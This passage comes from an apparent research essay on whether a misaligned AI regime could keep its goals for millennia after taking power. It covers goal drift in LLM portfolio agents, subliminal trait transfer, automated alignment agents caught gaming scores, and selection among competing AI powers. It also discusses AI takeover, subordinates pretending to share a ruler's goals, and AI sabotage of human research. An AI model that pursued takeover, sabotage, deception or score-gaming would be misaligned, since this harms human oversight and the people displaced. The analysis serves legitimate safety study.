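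This would be a serious problem for permanence if AI systems needed proofs before they could trust their successors, but nobody builds them that way. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a research note that builds on their work, relaxes their assumption that the agent knows what its future self will choose. Any error in the agent's predictions of its successor carries straight through to the result, so the error remains a permanent obstacle unless those predictions steadily improve.

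The formal work therefore shows only that one kind of reasoner can't be completely certain about an equal, not that goals must drift. An AI that accepted a small risk at each handover could still keep its goals for a very long time if those risks shrank fast enough. For instance, if it accepted a 2.5% risk of losing its goals the first time it changed itself, 1.25% the second time, and half as much each time after that, its total risk would never exceed 5%.

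*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a present-day system in which statistical tests, with a fixed error budget, must approve each change the system makes to itself. But the system may change only a small add-on and the software around a frozen base model, and the tests can only select among behaviours that the base model already produces. A regime that relied on this method alone would keep control of its goals by giving up any large improvement.

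### Drift in present-day agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether AI systems stick to their goals during a long task. They asked four language models to manage a share portfolio for a fictional firm and gave each a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over many rounds of trading, they sent each model news stories and emails, such as complaints from investors about low profits, that favoured the opposite goal. They never told it directly to change its goal.

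The drift score is how far the share of the budget invested in the right stocks fell under this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2, and the maximum is 1. With a plain statement of the goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was to maximise profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was to minimise emissions. A more forceful statement, which told them to ignore the other aim completely, greatly reduced drift.

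In a harder version, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to minimising emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 runs, some of which included 64 such rounds. In the most difficult conditions, however, it sometimes failed to sell a few stocks it should have sold.

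Arike and colleagues also investigated why the models drifted. When they replaced the profit-seeking rounds with one long, meaningless message, the models mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with random text, drift scores rose with the number of these replies. This suggests the models were imitating the behaviour in their own record, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

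Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, showed practically no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and asked it to continue for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drifted behavior. Models that reason at length before answering generally resisted better, but some identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it properly. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the test.

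In another test, they rewrote a model's instructions halfway through to switch its goal from profit to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. In this test, the models' past conduct outweighed the goal in their instructions. This would help a regime that had behaved well by its own standards for a thousand years, but harm one in which an earlier system had already gone astray.

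In these experiments, the written goal did not change, but some of the models stopped following it. Storing a goal separately from what a system learns is therefore not enough, since something must also keep the system acting on it. This weakens the hope that a separate module would solve the problem, though instructions control a language model's behavior much less tightly than a scoring formula controls a chess program's.

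The results are much weaker evidence about very long periods. The longest tests covered a little over 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The models also got their goals from instructions, and goals acquired in training might be more or less stable. The newer models' resistance to pressure suggests that such drift could become rare, and a regime could avoid inherited drift by starting each system from a clean state. When Menon and colleagues moved the test to a simulated emergency room, they found that the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting. Unclear instructions also caused some of the apparent drift. Some models didn't interpret their instructions as requiring them to sell shares they already held, and GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently once the instructions made this explicit.

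### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Successors might also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests its limits. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they later ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats, although it never saw the instruction.

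If goals passed between systems this easily, the effect could support either side of the debate. A misaligned AI that trained its successor on its own output might pass on goals it couldn't find or describe, which would get around part of Salib's argument. But a successor could also pick up a flaw that one of its teachers had recently developed, and inspecting the data would not reveal it.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The preference passed on only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large, and it did not pass on when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the wording around the questions. One model said "wolf" 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it said "wolf" about 50% of the time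 with its standard opening instructions, but only about 13% of the time without them. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

This effect therefore can't be relied on either to preserve a regime's goals or to spoil them. The traits in these experiments, such as a preference for wolves, were also much simpler than a goal that could guide a plan over a thousand years. Still, the experiments show that checking a successor's training data for anything suspicious is not always enough to know what it will learn.

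### Whether AI systems could solve alignment for themselves

An AI regime with no deadline could wait to build anything more capable than itself until it had solved alignment. Its members might be far better at research than people, and there is early evidence that AI systems can do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten known faults to reduce in small language models. The faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever a user believes). Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

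The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after about six hours of work on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

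One of their experiments comes closer to an AI aligning its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a test that covered all ten faults. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

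These results count against the claim that an AI could never align a more capable system, but they leave the harder part of the problem open. People had already identified the ten faults and built ways to measure them, whereas a misaligned AI would need to know whether its successor shared all its goals, including in situations that neither had met. It might have an advantage over people because it could run a million copies of itself through imagined situations and compare their choices with the successor's, but this would cover only situations it could imagine. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive lengthy training of other kinds, which a successor would probably need in order to become more capable.

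Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts produced a winning method. But an AI regime that delegated alignment to thousands of research agents would need to catch such cheating too, and more capable agents might hide it better.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains how automated alignment work could fail even if every agent were trying to help. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents gathers evidence that the next is safe. Some of this work involves judgements that nobody can easily check. For example, a system that does well on tests of honesty might behave differently once it has real power, and researchers must decide how much the tests reveal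 about that.

They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions. Suppose a regime runs ten tests on a new design, and each has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous difference in its goals. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as 10%. A regime that treated the tests as independent would be almost certain that the design was safe.

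In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't safely learn this way, because the first clear sign of a mistake may be a misaligned system already in use. They are writing about people who supervise AI agents, so not all their reasons apply to an AI regime. For instance, people may overlook AI errors because they don't look like human ones, but an AI supervisor might recognise them. However, AI systems that share their training may share blind spots, and this problem would be worse if no person checked their work. A regime with no rivals would have more time for safe tests than developers have now. It could keep a successor on an isolated machine for a century, but it couldn't observe what the successor would do with real power without giving the successor some.

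A superhuman AI could probably pass its goals to a successor with far less risk of changing them than people could manage today. How low the risk would need to be depends on the number of handovers, and there would be little reason to keep redesigning AI systems after technological maturity. If reaching maturity took a thousand redesigns, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a lasting change in goals, the original goals would have about a 37% chance of surviving. If the risk per redesign were 1 in 10,000, their chance of surviving would be about 90%.

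### Making copies or stopping altogether

A regime could avoid many redesigns by copying the AI systems it already had. An exact copy has the same goals as the original, even if neither system can describe them. Salib accepts this but thinks copies would often be rivals, because each copy's goals would probably refer to that copy. For example, a system trained to make paper clips would learn very little about its own actions if it were rewarded for every clip made anywhere in the world, so developers usually reward a system only for what it does itself. The system may therefore learn to care only about the paper clips it makes, and its copies would then compete with it for steel.

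This is more likely to cause conflict within the regime than to change its values. If one copy defeated all the others, the world would still fill up with bent metal, and people would have no more say than before. The copies might also agree to share the steel instead of fighting over it. The goals themselves would drift only if the copies changed as they learned, and resets and supervision by saved originals would help prevent that. Salib adds that a large group of identical agents can behave in ways that none of its members wants, as companies and governments sometimes do.

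Copies would be no smarter than the original, but they could run on faster chips. Salib considers faster hardware a fairly low-risk kind of self-improvement because it requires no new training. But he thinks a much faster mind might develop different priorities. To a system running at a thousand times its normal speed, an hour's drive would feel like six weeks, and it might lose interest in anything that required waiting for goods to arrive by road.

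The regime could also stop improving itself once nobody could challenge it. Salib suggests that AI systems might sabotage human research into better AI, for example by corrupting data or planting bugs, and a regime already in power could ban that research. Ending AI development would remove the risk that comes from new designs. But the systems would still learn from experience, which could shift their goals, and they would never get better at noticing such shifts.

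Stopping could also conflict with the goals the regime was trying to protect. Suppose its AI systems want to produce as many goods as possible, and a new design would double output forever but has a 1% chance of losing interest in output altogether. If they care only about expected output, they should accept, because a 99% chance of twice as much is worth nearly twice what they have now. They should accept the next such offer for the same reason. After 70 offers, the chance that the original goal had survived would be slightly under 50%, even though every decision was sensible by the AI systems' own standards.

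A patient regime could reduce the 1% risk before adopting the new design. If it expected to last a billion years, it could spend the first million on this and lose only about a thousandth of the time in which it could use the design. An AI with no rivals would therefore have good reason to wait, but one that expected a competitor to adopt the design first might have to take the 1% risk immediately.

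## The argument that competition would select for other goals

Suppose AI systems did learn to pass on their goals perfectly. If several groups of them shared the world, the groups whose goals helped them grow or fight would come to own more of it. The goals of whichever AI took over first could then lose almost all their influence, even if no AI system's goals ever changed.

### What selection needs

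In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes or living things. The members of a population must differ, they must pass on their traits, and some traits must help their holders survive or multiply more than other traits do.

A population of AI systems could meet all three conditions for natural selection. The systems would differ if rival companies or armies had built them, or if copies of one system had learned different things in different jobs. They would pass on their traits whenever they copied themselves or trained successors. And some would multiply faster, because whoever controls the chips and power stations has reason to give them to the systems that earn the most or win conflicts.

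An equation that George Price published in the same year separates selection from the drift between generations that the previous section discussed. Give each AI system a score *z*, which is 1 if it holds the original goal and 0 if it doesn't. The average score *Z* is then the share of systems that still hold the goal. Let *w* be the number of copies a system leaves in each round, and *W* the average of *w*. The share changes from one round to the next by

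Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *W*

The covariance term measures selection and is negative if systems with the original goal leave fewer copies than the others. The other term measures drift, because Δ*z* is the difference between a system's score and the average score of its copies. Suppose half the systems hold the original goal and leave 1.00 copies each, while the rest leave 1.02. Selection then lowers the goal's share by about half a percentage point per round. If 1% of the original-goal systems' copies also come out with a different goal, drift lowers it by about another half a point.

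Selection for goals stops if every system has the same goal, or if a system's goal doesn't affect how many copies it leaves. A defender of lasting lock-in can argue that either condition would hold.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied Lewontin's conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies and armies to compete by handing more and more decisions to AI systems, which he thinks will favour systems that replace people, deceive them and gain power. The paper is about how dangerous AI could arise rather than what would follow a takeover. But if competition had shaped the AI systems that seized power, it would keep shaping them afterwards unless the competition ended.

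Bostrom had already taken a similar process much further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined human minds that run on computers and can copy and edit themselves. Those that spent time on play, friendship or art would lose ground to those that only worked. In a more extreme version, the minds hand over one mental function after another to specialised programs, until no conscious being is left. Bostrom thought preventing such outcomes in the long run would take a singleton that could control evolution. A misaligned AI that wanted to protect its own goals from competition might need the same control.

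### A future that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because no one chose it.

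A compromise doesn't count as an evolutionary future. If AI systems with different goals divided the world by a treaty that each would have accepted in advance, they would have chosen the result, even though none got everything it wanted.

Competition could produce an evolutionary future by trapping everyone in a stable pattern that no one can leave without falling behind. It could also change the competitors' goals. In that case, ending the competition later wouldn't restore the original goals, because whoever ended it would already have different ones. If a misaligned AI's descendants fought rivals for ten thousand years before winning everything, they might lock in goals that the original AI never had.

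Assadi writes about humanity's future and treats an AI takeover as an alternative to an evolutionary future. But his definition refers to whichever actors are dominant before the competition begins, so it also fits AI systems that have taken power from people and still have to deal with each other.

On his account, an evolutionary future requires that there be no world government, no strong coordination between separate powers, and no strong advantage for defence over attack. A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but that help their users win, and separate powers could do the same by agreement. If defence were easy enough, each power could live as it liked and ignore its competitors.

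If competition is bound to shape the future when all three protections are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

This is only a lower bound, because a world government might exist and still fail to stop the competition. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers. If each probability were 50%, the bound would be 12.5%. For three equal probabilities to give a bound below 1%, each would have to be about 21% or less. Few people know enough about the distant future to be that confident about all three. But a defender of lock-in needs only one of the three protections to hold, so a sceptic has to doubt all of them.

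### Whether one AI would pull ahead

Hanson describes two routes to stable values: takeover and slow convergence on the fittest. Takeover requires one power to get far ahead of the rest and stay there. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says that only one scenario in MacAskill's book seems remotely able to bring this about, in which a single AI rapidly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he is sceptical that anything like it will happen. He also doesn't think immortality would help much, since immortal beings can compete too. He notes that until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria certainly compete.

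Assadi considers several ways one power could pull ahead. AI that improved AI might speed up a country's growth so much that it could conquer everyone else. A milder acceleration might also be enough. By his figures, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump could take a country from 15% to 95%. But several countries might speed up at almost the same time. Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, likewise points out that fast AI development needn't be concentrated.

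Even a huge economic lead might not let a country dominate its rivals. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. Conversely, a country no richer than its rivals might conquer the world if it alone could block nuclear missiles.

The historical trend is ambiguous. Human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to superpowers, which might suggest that a world government comes next, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Assadi adds that a world government might last a million years and then break up into competing states, after ruling for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life.

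These doubts matter less if one AI system, or a set of copies with the same goal, carries out the takeover, because the takeover would also remove its rivals. But a takeover could happen gradually, as many different AI systems gained control of different companies, armies and governments. People would lose power just as completely, while the new rulers would compete with each other from the start and have to rely on agreements or defence to protect their goals.

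**Agreements.** People sometimes keep agreements without a ruler to enforce them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey worried about overfishing, so they limited the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved to the next one every day. They policed the system themselves. AI powers might similarly agree to limit how often they copied themselves, or to ban designs whose goals nobody had checked.

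Such agreements are hard to enforce. Suppose two AI powers agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and to avoid fighting, they agree that it gets 60% of the disputed territory. The territory makes it stronger, so it can demand more the next year. The weaker power can foresee this and may prefer to fight now.

AI systems might have solutions that people lack. Many writers expect them to show each other their code to prove that they will keep a promise, or to jointly build a robot that enforces the deal. Assadi isn't convinced, because if the systems resemble today's, they might find their own code nearly as hard to read and rewrite as people find their own brains, though they might redesign themselves to be easier to read.

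A jointly built enforcer could also contain a trick known to only one side. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that would appear to verify nuclear warheads but would secretly let a country cheat. The winning program changed how much of the measurement data it compared, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country using it could have dismantled fakes, taken credit for disarming and kept its weapons. An AI inspector might spot such tricks far more reliably than people do, but AI programmers would also be better at hiding them.

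An AI power could safely pursue even a very wasteful goal if technology ever made attack difficult enough. The people of the Andaman Islands kept hunting and gathering while farmers took over most of the good land on the continents, because for a long time nobody could reach them. However, a defensive advantage would protect only what a power still held when the advantage appeared, so a power that had already fallen behind would keep only a small share.

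### Competition under a single ruler

Even a singleton might not end selection. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) argues that a world government would only change which traits are selected. If a government decided who could reproduce, those who were good at influencing it would leave more descendants. In an autocracy, these would be the people or AI systems that were best at winning the ruler's favour.

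If the ruling AI in the factory world gave more chips to the subordinates that pleased it most, and let them use those chips to make copies of themselves, its subordinates would become very good at pleasing it after many rounds. Some would please it because they also valued output, and others by pretending to. The ruler would have to tell them apart, and selection would make the pretenders it failed to catch steadily better at pretending.

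Making every new subordinate from a saved original would prevent this, though it would lose most of what the old ones had learned. The subordinates could still differ from each other, but they couldn't pass those differences on, so Lewontin's condition of inheritance would not be met.

Hanson argues that selection could eventually produce agents whose explicit goal is to have more descendants, which he calls one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. Human desires are a jumble of habits that led to many children in past environments, and some stop having that effect when the environment changes. An agent that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to have them in any environment. Hanson expects both biological and artificial descendants to develop this goal if their environment allows enough selection.

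He also warns against mistaking the spread of a goal's products for the spread of the goal. Someone's efforts might make the colour purple more common but use up resources that the person's whole way of life needs to reproduce itself. Fewer people of that kind would follow, and purple would then decline. Similarly, AI systems whose goal is to produce some output could fill warehouses with it for centuries while their share of the world's chips shrank.

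Hanson sees only one way to avoid this, which is for a strong government covering the whole civilisation to stop evolution or slow it greatly. He thinks this would risk a gradual decline, in which the civilisation kept its old values but fell further short of the influence it could have had. A ruler that cared only about keeping its goal might accept that decline.

If competition continued to its end instead, the result might be just as permanent, leaving people with no power in another future they could not change. Assadi suggests that once technology stops advancing, one set of practices could stay advantageous indefinitely, which would lock in the values that went with it.

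The winners might still carry traces of the first rulers' goals. Hanson acknowledges that selection may have several possible resting points, and that some might serve other values in addition to reproduction, though he thinks it would be hard to stay at one for long. Evolution on Earth has preserved some accidents despite fierce competition. Most land vertebrates, for example, still have the four-limbed body plan their ancestors had more than 350 million years ago.

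### Growing first and spending later

The main reply to the argument from competition is that agents with very different goals could compete in the same way. An AI that wants paper clips and an AI that wants only to spread would both start by building factories that build more factories. The paper-clip AI would make its clips once it was safe. If both systems grew equally fast until then, the covariance in Price's equation would be zero, and selection would have no effect on their goals. Assadi credits Carl Shulman with the earliest version of this argument he knows of, from 2012, and says Paul Christiano elaborated it in 2013.

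Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also thinks that who was rich a thousand years ago has had only a small effect on today's world, or at least an unpredictable one. But he sees a good chance that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI arrives will have very long-lasting consequences. If an AI's goals don't affect how fast its resources grow, those early shares would largely determine how much of the future's resources go to each goal.

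The reply works only if the AI is patient. Suppose that resources grow at 10% a year and an AI values goods next year 2% less than goods now. It will reinvest, because the growth outweighs the discount. If it values next year's goods 12% less, it will spend everything immediately and never grow. Competition would then remove that AI and its goals.

Human impatience may be a product of selection. In *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, Rogers (1994) calculates that this hypothesis implies a long-term interest rate of ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year. At that rate, something a generation away is worth half as much as the same thing now, just as a child inherits half of a parent's genes. An AI that made exact copies of itself would pass on everything, so selection might favor less impatience.

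Some goals can't be postponed, however patient the agent is. An AI whose goal is to keep living people comfortable has to provide for them now, and one whose goal is to preserve a forest can't cut it down and regrow it in a thousand years. The AI systems in the factory world might have either kind of goal. If their goal is to maximize the total number of goods ever made, they can spend centuries making only machines. If training gave them the goal of producing goods every day, they have to keep using resources for goods that could have gone to making machines.

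Pursuing its goal might slow an AI's growth only slightly. An AI that could grow at 10% a year would still grow at 9.9% if it spent on its goal 1% of what it would otherwise invest.

Guarding a goal could put an AI at a competitive disadvantage. An AI that doesn't care what goals its successors have can adopt every improvement immediately, while one that does care has to check each design first. The size of the disadvantage depends on how the delays accumulate. If new designs arrive from elsewhere at a fixed pace, an AI that spends a year checking each one is always a year behind. At 10% annual growth, it would have about 10% fewer resources than its rivals but still grow at the same rate.

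The delay is more serious if each design is needed to invent the next. Suppose a careless power takes ten years over each generation of designs, and a careful one takes eleven. The careful power would grow at about 9.1% a year instead of 10%. After a thousand years, it would be on its 91st generation while its rival was on its 100th. The careful power might be unable to manage a nine-generation gap in weapons, even if it could manage the gap in wealth.

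An AI may also hesitate to send out distant copies if it isn't sure they will stay loyal, while one that is happy for any descendant to prosper can send copies everywhere. England lost its American colonies, but founding them still spread its language and law much further than they would otherwise have gone.

Selection could favour carelessness about successors' goals only up to a point, because a lineage whose successors want something completely different doesn't reliably pass on its carelessness either. Selection might therefore favour a moderate level of care, high enough for descendants to resemble their ancestors and low enough to keep up with rivals. If so, an AI that insisted on preserving its goal exactly would be at a disadvantage for as long as serious competition lasted. The disadvantage would shrink if AI systems became so good at checking their successors that doing so took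 almost no resources.

### How far growth alone can go

This example is an illustration, not a forecast. Two lineages of AI systems have different goals and never fight. One grows at a continuous rate of 10% a year. The other uses a small share of its resources to pursue its goal, so it grows at 9.9%. The faster lineage starts with one thousandth of all resources.

The ratio of the faster lineage to the slower one grows by a factor of *e*<sup>0.001*t*</sup> in *t* years. For the faster lineage to end up with 999 parts in 1,000, the ratio has to go from 1:999 to 999:1, a factor of about a million. The natural logarithm of that factor is about 13.8, so the change takes 13.8 / 0.001, or about 13,800 years.

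That would be a short time in a billion-year future, but it is far longer than growth could continue. At 10% a year, resources would multiply by about 10<sup>43</sup> in 1,000 years. One kilogram of machinery would grow to outweigh the Milky Way, although nothing that left Earth could have travelled more than 1,000 light years. Growth would have to slow down or stop long before then. Even if it did continue for 1,000 years, the faster lineage's share would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.27%.

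A larger gap takes much less time and growth:

| Growth rate of the slower lineage (the faster grows at 10%) | Time for the faster lineage to go from 0.1% to 99.9% | Growth in total resources by then |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 13,800 years | 10<sup>597</sup> times |
| 9% | 1,380 years | 10<sup>57</sup> times |
| 5% | 276 years | 1 billion times |
| 0% | 138 years | 1,000 times |

The Sun gives out roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses. If that output set the limit on growth, the faster lineage could complete its rise only if the slower one grew at less than about 6.3% a year. Differences in growth alone could therefore almost eliminate an AI that spent half its investment on its goal, but they could have little effect on one that spent 1%. If lineages growing at 10% and 9.9% a year started with equal shares, they would reach the limit after about 300 years, and the slower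 one would still have around 42%.

Selection by growth can therefore eliminate goals that are very impatient or take a lot of resources away from growth, but the universe doesn't have enough room for it to eliminate goals that take only a little. It would leave a wide range of patient goals in place, including many that people would reject.

Selection through conflict and replacement can continue without growth. Suppose the total supply of energy is fixed, machines wear out every ten years, and two lineages compete for each vacant place. If machines from one lineage leave 1% more replacements than machines from the other, that lineage would again go from 0.1% to 99.9% of all machines in about 14,000 years, and this time no physical limit would stop it. Even with an advantage of one in a million per replacement, the same change would take about 140 million years.

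Competition would select for other goals only if one power's machines could displace another's. If the powers each replaced their own worn-out machines, and nobody could take them by force, their shares of the machines would never change. Shares could change only through war, theft or a market in which energy went to the highest bidder.

Economic competition could be as harsh as war. Assadi argues that modern people can keep uncompetitive habits partly because they live far above subsistence. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer, and they survive. But if wealth reached a limit and populations kept growing, the surplus would vanish. AI systems that could copy themselves in minutes might reach that point very quickly. Once each copy earned barely enough to pay for its electricity, a system that spent 1%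 of its income on another goal, such as making paper clips, would be unable to keep running.

Fast technological change has also protected uncompetitive practices, because the conditions that determine which practices win keep changing before the winners can take over completely. Assadi expects this protection to weaken if technology slows down. Selection could therefore become stronger just as growth ends, when AI systems that had postponed their goals are ready to pursue them. An AI that had kept 42% of the solar system would then have to use some of its resources for defence instead of paper clips for as long as anyone could attack it.

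War could also end selection. A power with a small lead might defeat all its rivals in one campaign, long before gradual replacement had much effect, and then forbid further competition. It might have won because of better weapons or luck, and its goal could then persist without being the fittest. The first AI systems to take power are therefore most exposed to competition early on, before any of them has won outright or found a way to secure its share.

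## Whether copying and hardware errors would build up

A regime that had beaten every rival would still have to store its goal on physical machines. Cosmic rays flip bits in memory, disks wear out, and copies sometimes differ from their originals. Sceptics argue that these faults, however rare, would add up over enough copies and years, just as small risks at each redesign would.

### The error threshold

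In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen described a limit on copying errors. He wanted to know how the first self-copying molecules could have kept their genetic information before cells had enzymes to repair it. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*, a survey of mathematical models of evolution, derives the limit for the simplest case.

Each molecule is a chain of *N* letters. One sequence, the master, leaves *W*<sub>0</sub> copies for every copy that any other sequence leaves. Copying gets each letter wrong with probability *μ*. If *μ* is small, the whole chain comes out right with probability of about *e*<sup>−*μN*</sup>, so the master leaves *W*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*μN*</sup> perfect copies of itself. It can hold its place only if that number is greater than one, which means that

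*μ* < ln *W*<sub>0</sub> / *N*

Suppose the master leaves four copies for every one a mutant leaves. With an average of 0.1 errors per copy, the master makes up about 87% of the population in the long run. With an average of one error per copy, it makes up about 16%. Its share falls to zero at an average of ln 4, or about 1.39, errors per copy, and above that rate the population wanders at random through the possible sequences.

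A rougher version of the rule, in *On the origin of the translation system and the genetic code*, is that copying can go on indefinitely if the average copy contains safely less than one error. This severely limits how long simple molecules can be. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* (Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry, 2014) notes that an error rate of 1% per letter, already optimistic for early life, allows a chain of no more than about 100 letters.

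An AI mind would be far longer. If it filled a petabyte (a million gigabytes), it would contain 8 quadrillion bits, so the original would survive only if copying got no more than about one bit in 8 quadrillion wrong. If a goal doesn't help its holder to multiply, *W*<sub>0</sub> is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so under the formula any error rate above zero eventually removes the original. This applies to the patient goals that could survive competition, because selection neither favours them nor weeds out their mutants.

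Some changes do no harm, though. According to Szilágyi and colleagues, the exact sequence of the hairpin ribozyme, a small RNA molecule that works as an enzyme, can survive an error rate of up to 4.2% per letter. Its folded shape, which matters more for its function, can survive 14.4%. An AI system might likewise keep its goal after many of its bits had changed.

A bigger weakness in the analogy is that Eigen's mutants reproduce, whereas a regime could check every copy and destroy the faulty ones before they did anything. Mutants could then never crowd out the original, and the remaining danger would be that too few clean copies survived to replace the old ones. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes between these two outcomes, the loss of a favoured type and the extinction of a whole population. If a system made ten copies of itself and each had a 1% chance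 of being faulty, destroying the faulty ones would not put it in danger of extinction.

### Self-replicating probes

Astronomers have argued for decades about whether copying errors could explain why nobody has found an alien von Neumann probe. Such a spacecraft would land on an asteroid, build copies of itself and send them to other stars, and these probes could fill the galaxy in a few million years. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, suggests that they break down along the way.

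His mechanism differs from Eigen's. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel pointed out that ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, are partly made of proteins themselves. A slightly faulty ribosome might therefore build faultier ribosomes, until the cell could make no working proteins. Similarly, a probe with an inaccurate lathe would make inaccurate parts for the next probe's lathe. Kowald stresses that this could happen without one bit changing in the probe's computers, so perfect data storage wouldn't prevent it.

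He illustrates the idea with a toy model in which each generation works 95% as well as the one before, and replication fails once performance drops to 10% of the original, which happens after 45 generations. If the stars are 5 light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home. They also slow down as they deteriorate, taking 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100.

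The decline is an assumption of the model, and Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid it, as cells do. If ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate settles at a stable level instead of rising. But Kowald argues that nobody would build a probe that accurate, because strict quality control would slow replication. The builders would live for a few thousand years at most, so they would want quick results from nearby stars.

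AI systems that wanted their goal to last for a million years would have a motive to keep errors from building up, which Kowald's builders lack. They would also have a way to do it, because manufacturing doesn't have to lose accuracy from one generation to the next. Since the nineteenth century, engineers have made very flat surfaces by rubbing three metal plates against each other in pairs and removing the high spots. The plates end up flatter than any tool they started with.

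Carl Sagan and William Newman feared that a probe whose instructions had mutated might copy itself without limit, like a cancer, and consume the galaxy. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that the physicist Frank Tipler had already answered this worry in the paper Sagan and Newman were criticising. Designers could build in limits on faulty reproduction, so that any mutated copy would never start working. A checksum, which is a short number calculated from a whole file, might be enough, because a changed file almost always gives a different number. With a good 256-bit checksum, a random change would go undetected about once in 10<sup>77</sup> times.

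Wiley also compares probe replication with cell division. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one per star, whereas a human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime. He concludes that even without any engineering, the risk of a cancerous probe should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. But he gives no evidence for his assumption that building a spacecraft is no more likely to produce a cancerous mutant than dividing a cell. His point about engineering is much stronger, since computers already copy data far more accurately than cells do.

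A check can fail. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) gives the example of cells with DNA damage they can't repair, which usually destroy themselves but sometimes survive and can cause cancer. Probes might also accept a copy as one of their own if its design was close enough to theirs. Small mutations would then pass, and if each probe compared its offspring only with itself, they could add up to a large change over many generations. An AI regime could avoid this by comparing every copy with the original file.

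### Keeping a petabyte for a billion years

Comparing a copy with the original helps only if the original hasn't changed. The simplest way to protect the original is to store each bit several times and use the majority value. If one of three copies of a bit flips from 0 to 1, the computer resets it to match the other two. The majority value becomes wrong only if a second copy flips before the reset.

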